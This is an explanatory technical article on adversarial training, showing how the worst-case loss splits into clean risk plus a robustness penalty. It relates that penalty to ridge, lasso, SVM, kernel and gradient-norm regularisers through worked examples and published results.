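# Adversarial robustness as a penalty added to the training loss

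## What does it mean to write a worst-case loss as a penalty?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases come from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer. They also tested a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from blank to ink raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read digits altered that much. Bungert and Schmitt (2026) note in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* that such attacks now affect large language models too.

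The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered inputs in place of the original ones. The altered inputs are harder, so the model minimises a larger loss than it would in ordinary training. Regularisation, a much older practice in statistics, also increases the training loss. It adds a term that grows with the complexity of the function, so that training does not simply fit the noise in the data. This similarity raises the question of how far adversarial training is a form of regularisation, and what the added term is.

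### Clean risk and robust risk

Supervised learning starts from pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as an image and y is the answer the model should give. Training picks one function f from a hypothesis class H, such as all linear functions of x or all neural networks of one architecture. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores a single prediction. The usual loss for numerical answers is the squared loss, (f(x) − y)². For labels, the 0–1 loss is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Smooth substitutes such as the logistic loss are easier to minimise.

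The clean risk of f is its expected loss over the distribution that the pairs come from. That distribution is unknown, so training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training pairs. The algebra below holds for both, since the empirical risk is the clean risk for a distribution that puts equal weight on each training pair.

Now let an adversary replace x by x + δ, where the size of δ, in some stated norm, is at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget. In the maximum norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any one coordinate; in the Euclidean norm it is ordinary distance. The adversary knows f and y, may choose a different δ for every pair, and may not touch y. The robust risk is the expected loss under the worst choice:

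robust risk of f = E[ sup ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], with the supremum over all δ of size at most ε.

The supremum is the largest loss, or the value the losses approach if there is no largest one. Adversarial training minimises this quantity over H. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a maximisation inside a minimisation, and traces problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

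No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so training has to search for it. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent, since it raises the loss). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) gives the standard update, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, moves each coordinate of δ a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and brings δ back inside the budget if it has left. PGD repeats this update. The loss usually has many local peaks as a function of δ, and PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest. Because any δ it finds is within the budget, the loss there cannot exceed the true worst case, so in practice adversarial training minimises an underestimate of the robust risk.

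### The identity

Inside the expectation, subtract the clean loss of each pair and add it back. This gives

robust risk of f = clean risk of f + P_ε(f),

where P_ε(f) = E[ sup ℓ(f(x + δ), y) − ℓ(f(x), y) ].

The robustness penalty P_ε is the average amount by which the adversary can raise the loss. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) study training objectives of the form clean risk plus λP_ε, and note that λ = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. With the 0–1 loss, P_ε is the share of inputs that f classifies correctly but that the adversary can push across the decision boundary. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) calls this share the boundary error and likewise splits the robust error into clean error plus boundary error.

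The penalty is never negative, because the adversary can always choose δ = 0. It never falls as ε grows, because a larger budget only adds options. At ε = 0 the penalty is zero, because δ = 0 is the only option. These properties hold for any norm, even if f is discontinuous or the loss is nonconvex. A constant function has zero penalty at every budget, since changing the input does not change its output. The penalty alone therefore cannot select a useful function, so the training objective also needs the clean risk.

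Many training methods that mix clean and altered inputs use the same sum with a different weight. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on α times the clean loss plus (1 − α) times the loss on the altered input. This equals the clean loss plus (1 − α) times the excess. They set α to 0.5, which gives half the penalty of adversarial training, and approximated the true supremum with a fast one-step attack.

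### A worked example

Suppose a linear function f(x) = w·x has weights w = (2, −1), the input is x = (1, 1) and the correct answer is y = 2. The prediction is 2 − 1 = 1, which is too low by 1, so the squared loss is 1. Now suppose an adversary can move each coordinate by at most 0.1. Because the prediction is already too low, the adversary does the most harm by lowering it further. It reduces the first coordinate to 0.9, because that weight is positive, and raises the second to 1.1, because that weight is negative. The prediction drops to 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7. The residual (the gap between answer and prediction) grows from 1 to 1.3, and the loss from 1 to 1.69. The penalty on this data point is the increase in loss, 0.69.

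The residual grew by 0.3, which is the budget of 0.1 times 3, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. That sum is a dual norm. For any norm used to measure perturbations, the dual norm of w is the largest value w·δ can take when δ has size one, which is the most an adversary with a unit budget can move a linear function. Under the maximum norm, the adversary can push every coordinate to its limit in the harmful direction, so the effects add up and the dual norm is the sum of absolute values. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 the residual would have grown by 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22, and the penalty would have been about 0.50. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that the residual grows by the budget times the dual norm of the weights for every linear model with squared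 loss.

It matters a lot that the perturbation is the worst one rather than a typical one. If each coordinate moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the four equally likely residuals would be 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. The average squared loss would be 1.05, and the penalty would shrink from 0.69 to 0.05. With thousands of coordinates the gap tends to widen, because random changes mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this in networks trained on handwritten digits. A network trained without perturbations had an error rate of 89.4% on adversarial examples. Training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel reduced it only to 86.2%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

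### When the identity tells one something

The difference between any two training objectives can be called a penalty, so the identity by itself is only a relabelling. P_ε as defined above still contains the supremum, so computing it requires the same search as computing the robust risk. The rewriting becomes useful when P_ε can be recognised as a familiar quantity, such as a norm of the weights, an average slope of the function, or the length of a decision boundary.

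The penalty can be a norm, a slope or a boundary length, depending on the setting. For some linear models, the norm is exact. For small budgets, the slope is a good approximation, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) uses a gradient term of this kind to remove the supremum and then derive the trained estimator's statistical behavior. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022) shows that with the 0–1 loss and no restriction on the shape of the classifier, the penalty is exactly ε times a kind of perimeter. The paper also notes that in more general settings it is often unknown whether any tractable penalty reproduces the worst-case problem. The common fallback is to expand the inner maximum for small ε and keep the leading term.

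One practical reason to remove the supremum is that gradient-based training assumes the objective has a gradient, and taking a supremum can make the objective non-differentiable. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, gives the gradient when there is a single worst perturbation, but Bungert and Schmitt consider that assumption too strong for most real situations. Automatic differentiation returns an answer anyway, which is perhaps why practitioners seldom worry about the problem.

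### How it differs from an ordinary regulariser

An ordinary regularised objective has the form clean risk + λR(f). In the lasso, a standard method for linear regression, R is the sum of the absolute weights; in ridge regression it is the sum of their squares. Either can be computed from the weights alone, and λ simply multiplies it. For w = (2, −1) the lasso term is 3λ whatever the data look like. The robustness penalty of the same w behaves quite differently, as one can see by varying the worked example (maximum norm throughout):

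| Answer y | Budget ε | Loss | Clean loss | Worst-case loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | squared | 1 | 1.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.1 | squared | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.1 | squared | 9 | 10.89 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 0.2 | squared | 1 | 2.56 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.1 | absolute | 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Every row uses the same weights and input. Changing only the correct answer moves the penalty from 0.09 to 1.89, because under squared loss an extra error adds more to the loss when the error is already large. Doubling the budget more than doubles the penalty, so ε doesn't simply scale the penalty as λ would. The penalty reduces to ε times a norm of the weights, like a lasso term, only in the last row, where the loss is the absolute error.

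For logistic regression with a maximum-norm budget, Goodfellow and colleagues found that ε times the sum of absolute weights appears inside the loss, where it reduces the model's margin of confidence. The logistic loss is nearly flat once the model is right by a wide margin, so this penalty fades, while a lasso term, which is added outside the loss, does not. On handwritten digits, they got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, but a lasso penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) adds that the contrast is somewhat weaker with a medium ε, because the network then fits the data poorly for much of its training. During that time the loss is nearly linear, so the effect is much the same as adding the norm to the objective.

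The penalty also depends on where the data lie. It takes account of f only within ε of the data, so jumps in f elsewhere do not increase it. Bungert and colleagues call their perimeter a data-driven regulariser because a stretch of boundary through a crowded region adds more to the penalty than the same stretch through an empty one. The budget ε enters their formula twice, as the factor multiplying the perimeter, like a λ, and as the width of the strips used to measure the perimeter.

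The definition lets the adversary change x but keeps y fixed, which assumes that the correct label is the same everywhere within the budget. Suggala and colleagues object that this is sometimes false. If two inputs less than ε apart belong to different classes, a function that labels both correctly still incurs a penalty on each. They propose counting only perturbations that don't change the label given by a reference classifier, such as a human observer. The objection seems right in principle, but acting on it requires access to the reference classifier near every training point, while the usual definition requires only the existing labels.

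### Penalty or constraint

Another way to pursue robustness is to constrain the hypothesis class, for instance by admitting only linear functions whose weights have a norm below some cap. This constraint excludes all other functions, however well they fit. A penalty keeps every function in H available, and training can still select one with a large P_ε if its clean risk is low enough to offset the larger penalty.

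Adding a penalty is still related to setting a cap on it. Suppose that f minimises clean risk plus P_ε over H. Then no function in H with an equal or smaller penalty can have a lower clean risk, since its sum would be lower than f's. So if training finds the minimum, an adversarially trained model has the lowest clean risk of all functions in H that are at least as robust by this measure. The cap is the model's own penalty, which is known only after training. The converse does not hold in general, because neural networks lack convexity and there may be caps that no weight on the penalty reproduces.

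The penalty's effect also depends on the class of functions. With squared loss, a linear function has zero penalty only if all its weights are zero. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a large enough network can be flat around each training point and still give different outputs at different points. If no two training points with different answers lie within 2ε of each other, a rich enough class contains a function with zero loss and zero penalty on the training set, so there is no need to trade one off against the other, as there can be with linear functions at the same ε.

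Robey minimises the robust risk subject to the clean risk staying below a chosen level ρ. He objects to weighted sums of the two risks because the right weight varies from task to task, and because the theory that bounds the whole sum on new data gives no guarantee for each term separately. To solve the constrained problem, he adds the clean risk back into the objective with a multiplier, which the algorithm adjusts during training. The objective is then a weighted sum again, but he chooses ρ by hand instead of the weight.

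## When is the penalty exactly a norm of the weights?

For a linear function f(x) = w·x, the supremum inside the robustness penalty has a closed form. Write r = y − w·x for the residual and ‖w‖_* for the dual norm of the weights. As already noted, the worst perturbation increases |r| by ε‖w‖_*, so the worst squared loss is

(|r| + ε‖w‖_*)².

Expanding the square and subtracting the clean loss r² leaves the penalty on one data point:

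2ε|r|‖w‖_* + ε²‖w‖_*².

In the example above, |r| is 1, the dual norm is 3 and ε is 0.1, so the two terms are 0.6 and 0.09, which add up to the 0.69 found there. Averaging over the training set replaces |r| with the mean absolute residual, written m̄ below. An intercept changes nothing, because the adversary cannot move it.

### Term by term against ridge and lasso

| Method | Term added to the mean squared error |
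|---|---|
| Ridge regression | λ‖w‖₂² |
| Lasso | λ‖w‖₁ |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean budget | 2εm̄‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂² |
| Adversarial training, maximum-norm budget | 2εm̄‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁² |

Here ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean norm and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The ε² term depends only on the weights, so it is a regulariser in the ordinary sense. It is exactly a ridge term with λ = ε² when the budget is Euclidean, and ε² times the square of the lasso's norm when the budget is in the maximum norm.

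The other term contains the unsquared norm. Under a maximum-norm budget it looks like a lasso term with λ = 2εm̄, except that m̄ shrinks as the model fits the data better. The strength of this penalty therefore depends on the remaining errors.

An unsquared norm has a corner at w = 0 that a squared norm lacks, which is why the lasso can set weights to exactly zero and ridge regression cannot. Adversarial training has this corner under both budgets. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that w = 0 is a minimiser if and only if ε is at least ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σ|yᵢ|, where the norm in the numerator is the one that measures perturbations. In their example, a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, the ridge coefficients decay slowly towards zero as the regularisation gets stronger, while the adversarially trained coefficients under a Euclidean budget all drop to zero at an ε of about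 0.3.

### Why a robust model may fit its training data exactly

A small budget, by contrast, can leave the fitted weight unchanged. For a single training point with x = 1 and y = 1, and a single weight w, the robust loss is (|1 − w| + ε|w|)². Between w = 0 and w = 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 − (1 − ε)w. Outside that range, both of its terms grow as w moves further away. If ε is below 1, the expression decreases between 0 and 1, so the minimiser is w = 1, a perfect fit. If ε is above 1, it increases and the minimiser is w = 0. At ε = 1, every w between 0 and 1 minimises the loss.

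Ridge regression on the same point minimises (1 − w)² + λw², which gives w = 1/(1 + λ). The lasso gives w = 1 − λ/2 until λ reaches 2.

| ε or λ | Adversarial training | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The |r| term causes this. Near a perfect fit, the squared loss is almost flat, so shrinking a small residual further barely lowers the loss, and ridge and lasso leave some residual in exchange for smaller weights. The term 2ε|r|‖w‖_* has a corner at r = 0, so for a given ‖w‖_* it falls at a constant rate as the residual shrinks to zero.

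With more data the same thing happens whenever the model has enough freedom. Suppose there are n training points and more than n features, and that no training input is a linear combination of the others. Then many weight vectors fit every point exactly. On any of them the residuals vanish and the robust risk is just ε²‖w‖_*², so the best of them is the one with the smallest dual norm, the minimum-norm interpolator. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, showed that this interpolator minimises the robust risk over all weight vectors for every budget below some positive threshold. The 2023 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues gives the exact threshold:

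ε̄ = 1 / (n · max |αᵢ|).

The numbers αᵢ, one per training point, maximise Σ αᵢyᵢ subject to ‖Σ αᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ 1. They are dual variables, and |αᵢ| is the rate at which the smallest possible norm falls if the model accepts a little error on point i. That error raises the loss on one point, while the smaller norm lowers the loss on all n points, which explains the factor n. In the one-point example, α is 1 and the threshold is 1, as found above.

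Ridge regression and the lasso reach minimum-norm interpolators only in the limit as λ goes to zero, whereas adversarial training reaches them abruptly, at a positive budget. In simulations with 60 training points and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error of adversarial training drop abruptly at the predicted ε̄, while the error of ridge and lasso declined smoothly.

Every ε up to ε̄ therefore leads to the same function, so a model trained against a tiny perturbation is already optimal on its training data against perturbations of size ε̄. In most of their experiments the threshold grew as they added features, which they think partly explains why heavily overparameterised linear models can be robust. This robustness depends on matching norms, however. If the interpolator has the smallest Euclidean norm but the attack uses the maximum norm, their bound on the extra error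 grows with the square root of the number of features.

### When the solution is a ridge or lasso solution

Above the threshold, some residuals are nonzero, so the penalty depends on m̄ again. If m̄ did not depend on w, the penalty would depend only on ‖w‖_* and increase with it. Minimising the sum would then be equivalent to minimising the squared error under a cap on the norm, which is what the lasso and ridge regression do.

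Ribeiro and colleagues show that the penalty depends on the weights only through their norm when the answers y are all positive, each feature averages to zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its answer. For the last condition, they require ‖w‖_* ≤ |yᵢ|/‖xᵢ‖ at every point. No residual is then negative, so |r| = y − w·x, and because the features average to zero, the mean of |r| is ȳ, the mean of y. The penalty becomes 2εȳ‖w‖_* + ε²‖w‖_*², with ȳ fixed by the data. An adversarially trained solution that meets the conditions is also a lasso solution under a maximum-norm budget, or a ridge solution under a Euclidean one, for some λ, though no closed formula converts ε into that λ.

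These restrictive conditions describe the strongly regularised part of the range, where the weights are small. The paper also derives an approximate version for features distributed symmetrically around zero, which doesn't require y to be positive. This probably explains why, as the regularisation varies on the diabetes data, the coefficients under a maximum-norm budget follow almost the same curves as the lasso's, including the exact zeros.

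### A budget that does not depend on the noise

The changing coefficient m̄ lets us choose ε without knowing the noise level. Suppose the features are bounded and the answers come from a true linear function plus noise with standard deviation σ. The usual guarantee for the lasso requires λ to be at least of the order σ√(log p / n), where p is the number of features, so computing this value requires knowing σ. For adversarial training with a maximum-norm budget, Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound of the same order with ε proportional to √(log p / n), which doesn't depend on σ.

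This is because, in the proof, the lower bound on the lasso's λ is proportional to the noise, so doubling the noise doubles the bound. The lower bound on ε is a ratio with the noise in both the numerator and the denominator, so doubling the noise leaves it unchanged. The lasso-like coefficient in the penalty is 2εm̄, and m̄ roughly measures how noisy the data are, so the coefficient adjusts to the noise automatically.

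The bound applies to predictions at the training inputs. Only the choice of budget is independent of the noise, so noisier data still give a larger error. For large n, the recommended ε is also above the interpolation threshold, as it should be, because a model that fits every point exactly also fits the noise. The authors used this rule to set ε when predicting a trait from genetic markers in a wheat dataset, with a random vector in place of the unknown noise. The result was comparable to that of a lasso whose λ they had tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data.

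### Perturbing the whole data matrix

Optimisation researchers studied a closely related problem, robust regression, well before anyone used the term "adversarial example". Put the training inputs into a matrix X, with one row per example and one column per feature, and the answers into a vector y. Robust regression finds the weights w that minimise the largest value of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ over some set of allowed matrices Δ. The loss is the Euclidean length of the whole residual vector rather than an average of the squared residuals.

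In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) showed how to solve such problems with about as much computation as one singular value decomposition, a routine matrix operation. They interpreted the method as a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which includes ridge regression. If only X is uncertain, and the square root of the sum of squared entries of its perturbation Δ is at most ρ, the worst case is exactly ‖y − Xw‖₂ + ρ‖w‖₂.

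The lasso's norm appears when the budget applies to each feature separately. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let the adversary change column i of X by any vector of Euclidean length up to cᵢ, and proved that the worst case equals

‖y − Xw‖₂ + Σ cᵢ|wᵢ|.

The proof starts from the fact that changing column i shifts the residual vector by wᵢ times the change, and this shift has length at most cᵢ|wᵢ|. By the triangle inequality, the length of the shifted residual vector cannot exceed the value given by the formula. The adversary reaches this limit by pointing every column's change along the residual vector, with signs chosen so that all the shifts lengthen it. If all the cᵢ are equal, the result is the square-root lasso, named for using the square root of the sum of squared residuals where the lasso uses the sum itself. An adversary who may shift the whole data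 distribution leads to the same estimator.

The theorem has since appeared in textbooks, including *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026). It ties the strength of the penalty to something that may be measurable, such as the error of the instrument that recorded a feature, and it allows a different cᵢ for each feature. Xu and colleagues also use it to explain why the lasso discards features. Their explanation is roughly that a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it remains relevant under every allowed perturbation.

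Adversarial training, by contrast, bounds each row of Δ, since every example has its own limit. Taking a root does not change which w is best, so adversarial training fits the same framework, as the 2022 and 2023 papers by Ribeiro and co-authors point out. But the worst case is no longer the length of the residual vector plus a norm of the weights. With two examples, one feature, w = 1 and clean residuals of 3 and 0, an adversary who may move each example by 1 produces residuals of 4 and 1, with a length of √17, or about 4.12. An adversary who may instead change the whole column by a vector of length √2, the length of (1, 1), puts the entire change into the first example. The residual vector then has length 3 + √2, or about 4.41. With clean residuals of 3 and 3, both adversaries produce a length of about 5.66, because the best column change is then also spread evenly.

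Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out when such a worst case is exactly a loss plus a norm. With row-by-row budgets, it is exact if the loss is the sum of absolute residuals or the largest absolute residual, but not if it is their Euclidean length. For the Euclidean length under a maximum-norm budget, the worst case lies between ‖y − Xw‖₂ + ε‖w‖₁ and ‖y − Xw‖₂ + √n ε‖w‖₁. In the example with residuals 3 and 0, these bounds are 4 and 4.41. With 10,000 training points, the coefficients of ‖w‖₁ in the two bounds differ by a factor of 100, so the bounds alone give little information about how strong the regularisation is.

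They also construct cases in which a solution of the robust problem does not solve the corresponding penalised problem for any λ, and cases of the reverse. The two methods can still agree closely on well-behaved data, as in the near-identical curves on the diabetes data, but this is not guaranteed in general. Treating adversarially trained regression as a lasso with an unusual λ is therefore safe only under conditions like those above.

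### Classifiers

For classification, let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x. The product y w·x is the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the model is more confident. Losses such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−margin)) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin) never increase with the margin, so the adversary wants the margin as low as possible. A perturbation within the budget can lower it by at most ε‖w‖_*, and some perturbation does. The worst loss is therefore

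ℓ(y w·x − ε‖w‖_*).

The derivation requires no other property of the loss. Ribeiro and colleagues also cover convex losses that are not monotone. For these, the worst case is whichever end of the range, w·x + ε‖w‖_* or w·x − ε‖w‖_*, gives the larger loss.

The hinge loss shows most clearly how a penalty inside the loss fades. A point with a margin below 1 is on the sloping part of the loss, and the adversary raises its loss by the full ε‖w‖_*. A point with a margin above 1 + ε‖w‖_* has zero loss before and after the attack, so it adds nothing to the penalty. Between these values the penalty falls in a straight line. Weight decay, the general name for adding a norm of the weights to the loss, does not fade. With ε‖w‖_* = 0.3:

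| Margin | Hinge penalty | Logistic penalty | Weight decay with the same coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.3 | 0.298 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.161 | 0.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.084 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.3 |

So for these two losses, the robustness penalty is at most weight decay with coefficient ε. The hinge penalty equals that maximum at every margin below 1, even for correctly classified points, while the logistic penalty comes close to it only for points that the model gets badly wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore describe weight decay as more "worst case" than adversarial training. They add that the penalty is not guaranteed to fade as training proceeds, because a model too simple to fit the data never gets ample margins, and adversarial training then makes its underfitting worse.

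The overestimate grows when there are more than two classes. The classifier then has one weight vector per class, and penalising each vector's norm amounts to assuming that the adversary can attack every class's score separately. But the adversary must use the same perturbation against all the scores, and usually no single perturbation aligns with every weight vector. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the overestimate is larger still in deep networks. In their experiments on handwritten digits, weight-decay coefficients small enough for training to succeed gave no regularising benefit.

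Unlike weight decay, the penalty does not always limit the norm of the weights. Multiplying w by 10 multiplies both the margins and ε‖w‖_* by 10. If some w classifies every training point correctly even after the worst perturbation, scaling it up therefore drives the robust logistic loss towards zero. The penalty still affects the direction of w in this case.

### A shared budget and the support vector machine

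The support vector machine, or SVM, is a classical method that minimises the total hinge loss plus a norm of the weights. Its penalty is outside the loss, so per-example budgets do not produce it. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found an adversary that does. This adversary has one budget c for the entire training set and may divide it among the examples in any way, as long as the sizes of all the perturbations add up to at most c. If the training data are not separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every training point right, the worst total hinge loss is exactly

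total clean hinge loss + c‖w‖_*.

The hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so however the adversary splits the budget, the total increase is at most c‖w‖_*. The adversary can reach this bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, which is already on the sloping part of the loss. Because the data are not separable, every w misclassifies at least one point. The usual SVM penalises the squared Euclidean norm, but Xu and colleagues note that the squared and unsquared versions are equivalent after a change of coefficient.

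A two-point example shows why the condition is needed. Let c‖w‖_* = 1, so the norm penalty is 1. If the margins are 2 and −0.5, using the whole budget on the second point raises its hinge loss from 1.5 to 2.5, an increase equal to the penalty. If the margins are 2 and 3, using the whole budget on the first point lowers its margin to 1, where the hinge loss is still zero, so the adversary causes no increase. For separable data, the norm penalty is therefore only an upper bound on the increase in loss.

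Xu and colleagues regard per-example budgets as too pessimistic for ordinary noise, because they allow every example to receive its worst perturbation at once. If each of n examples may move by c, the perturbations can add up to nc, and the implied coefficient on the norm can be just as large. They cite earlier experiments in which a plain SVM often did better than a classifier with per-example budgets when the disturbance was neutral noise. Their objection is much weaker if an attacker can alter every input, as with spam. The choice between the two penalties therefore depends partly on whether the disturbance comes from noise or from an attacker.

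### Kernel models

The formulas for linear models also apply to some nonlinear functions. A kernel method maps each input x to a feature vector φ(x), possibly with infinitely many coordinates, and learns a function f that is linear in those features. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), so the method never has to compute the feature vectors themselves. Each f has a norm, ‖f‖_H, which for common kernels is larger for more irregular functions. Kernel ridge regression penalises the square of this norm.

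If the adversary perturbs the input x, the nonlinear map φ gets in the way and the inner maximum generally has no formula. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary perturb φ(x) instead. Everything is then linear again, the norm is its own dual, and the worst squared loss with budget ε in feature space is

(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖_H)².

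This is the linear regression formula with ‖f‖_H in place of ‖w‖_*. It is exact for attacks on the features and an upper bound for attacks on the input that move φ(x) by no more than ε. The upper bound is usually not an equality because most points near φ(x) in feature space do not correspond to any input. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), a small input change of length d moves the feature vector by about d√(2γ), so a narrower kernel requires a larger ε to cover the same input attack.

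Xu and colleagues had already extended the SVM result to kernels in the same way, with a shared budget in feature space. The non-separability condition is a serious restriction there, because the mapped training data are always separable with a Gaussian kernel. The squared-loss formula doesn't need this condition.

To minimise the kernel objective, Ribeiro and co-authors rewrite each squared sum as the minimum of r²/η + ε²‖f‖_H²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1. For fixed η, the problem is kernel ridge regression with each example weighted by its 1/η. The algorithm alternates between solving that problem and updating η, whose best value is |r|/(|r| + ε‖f‖_H). Examples with small residuals therefore get large weights, which again pulls the solution towards an exact fit. The procedure usually converges within a few rounds.

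Here too, the choice of ε does not depend on the noise level σ. With ε proportional to 1/√n, the bound on the error at the training inputs is of order σR/√n, where R is the norm of the true function. Kernel ridge regression achieves this rate only if λ is chosen according to the ratio σ/R. If λ is chosen without knowing this ratio, the bound has σ² + R² in place of σR.

On Abalone, a standard regression dataset, this default budget matched a cross-validated kernel ridge regression on clean data. Both had an R² of 0.57, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. Under a maximum-norm attack of size 0.1, the default model's R² fell to 0.13 and the ridge model's to −0.16. A model with a fixed feature budget of 0.1 had an R² of 0.30 under attack, but only 0.38 on clean data. Kernel models trained directly against input perturbations reached only −0.14 and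 −0.11 under the same attack. The paper suggests that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. That could explain why solving it exactly gave better results here than approximately solving the input-perturbation problem, even though the latter matches the attack more closely.

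## What does the penalty look like for a neural network?

A neural network's slope varies from input to input, so no single norm of the weights gives its penalty. But a smooth network is almost linear near any one input. If the adversary's budget is small, the perturbed input stays in that neighbourhood, and the linear calculation applies with the input gradient in place of the weight vector. The input gradient, ∇ₓℓ, lists the rate at which the loss changes with each input coordinate.

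### The small-budget formula

Fix one training pair, write ℓ(x) for its loss as a function of the input alone, and let g be the input gradient at x. A first-order Taylor expansion predicts the loss nearby with a straight line:

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + g·δ + remainder.

Suppose the gradient is L-Lipschitz in the input, meaning that moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most Ld. (The attack's norm measures the distance, and the dual norm measures the change in the gradient.) On the way from x to x + δ, the slope differs from its starting value by at most L times the distance covered so far. Adding up these differences along the path gives a remainder between −L‖δ‖²/2 and L‖δ‖²/2.

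By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value of g·δ within the budget is ε‖g‖_*. The remainder can change this by at most Lε²/2 either way. Averaging over the data gives

P_ε(f) ≈ ε × average of ‖∇ₓℓ‖_*, with an error of at most Lε²/2.

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) work out the two common cases in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*. Under a maximum-norm budget, the perturbation that most increases the linear part of the loss moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used, and the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Under a Euclidean budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the penalty is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

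Linear regression is a useful check because its exact penalty is known. The gradient of the squared loss is −2rw, so the formula gives 2ε|r|‖w‖_*, the first of the two terms in the exact penalty. The constant L is 2‖w‖_*², so the bound allows an error of ε²‖w‖_*², which equals the second term.

For a two-class network f with the logistic loss, the chain rule turns the penalty on one point into ε‖∇ₓf‖_* / (1 + e^margin). The penalty therefore shrinks on confident predictions, as it does for linear classifiers, and training can reduce it by raising margins as well as by reducing the network's slope. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (Seck, Loosli and Canu, 2019) avoids this by penalising the slopes of the network's outputs instead of the slope of the loss.

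### From double backpropagation to adversarial training

Gradient penalties are about two decades older than adversarial training. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced one in *Improving Generalization Performance Using Double Backpropagation* (1992). They wanted better accuracy on new data and reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output much. Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a network. Their method runs it once to find the input gradient and again, through that first calculation, to find how the penalty changes with the weights.

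Several papers connected the two ideas in 2015 and 2016. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) described adversarial training as robust optimisation that alternates between finding bad perturbations and updating the weights. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu and Huang, 2015) replaced the loss in the inner maximum with its linear approximation. This produces a family of gradient penalties, one for each norm.

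Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, showed that many existing training methods were already minimising such a penalty. To train on λ times the sum of absolute values of g, one needs the derivative of that sum with respect to the weights θ. This involves second derivatives, but only their product with the vector v = sign(g), and a difference of two ordinary gradients approximates that product:

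[∇_θ ℓ(x + φv) − ∇_θ ℓ(x)] / φ, for a small number φ.

The input x + φv is exactly the one-step adversarial example. Multiplying by λ and adding the ordinary weight gradient gives

(1 − λ/φ) ∇_θ ℓ(x) + (λ/φ) ∇_θ ℓ(x + φv).

This is a training step on a mixture of the clean and the adversarial example. With λ = φ the clean example drops out, leaving one-step adversarial training, and with λ = φ/2 the two have equal weight, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments. Because φ is not infinitely small, the step matches only an approximation to the gradient penalty. The update also ignores how the adversarial example changes with the weights. Ororbia and colleagues regard this omission as a further approximation, but by Danskin's theorem it introduces no error when the perturbation is the unique worst one within a fixed budget.

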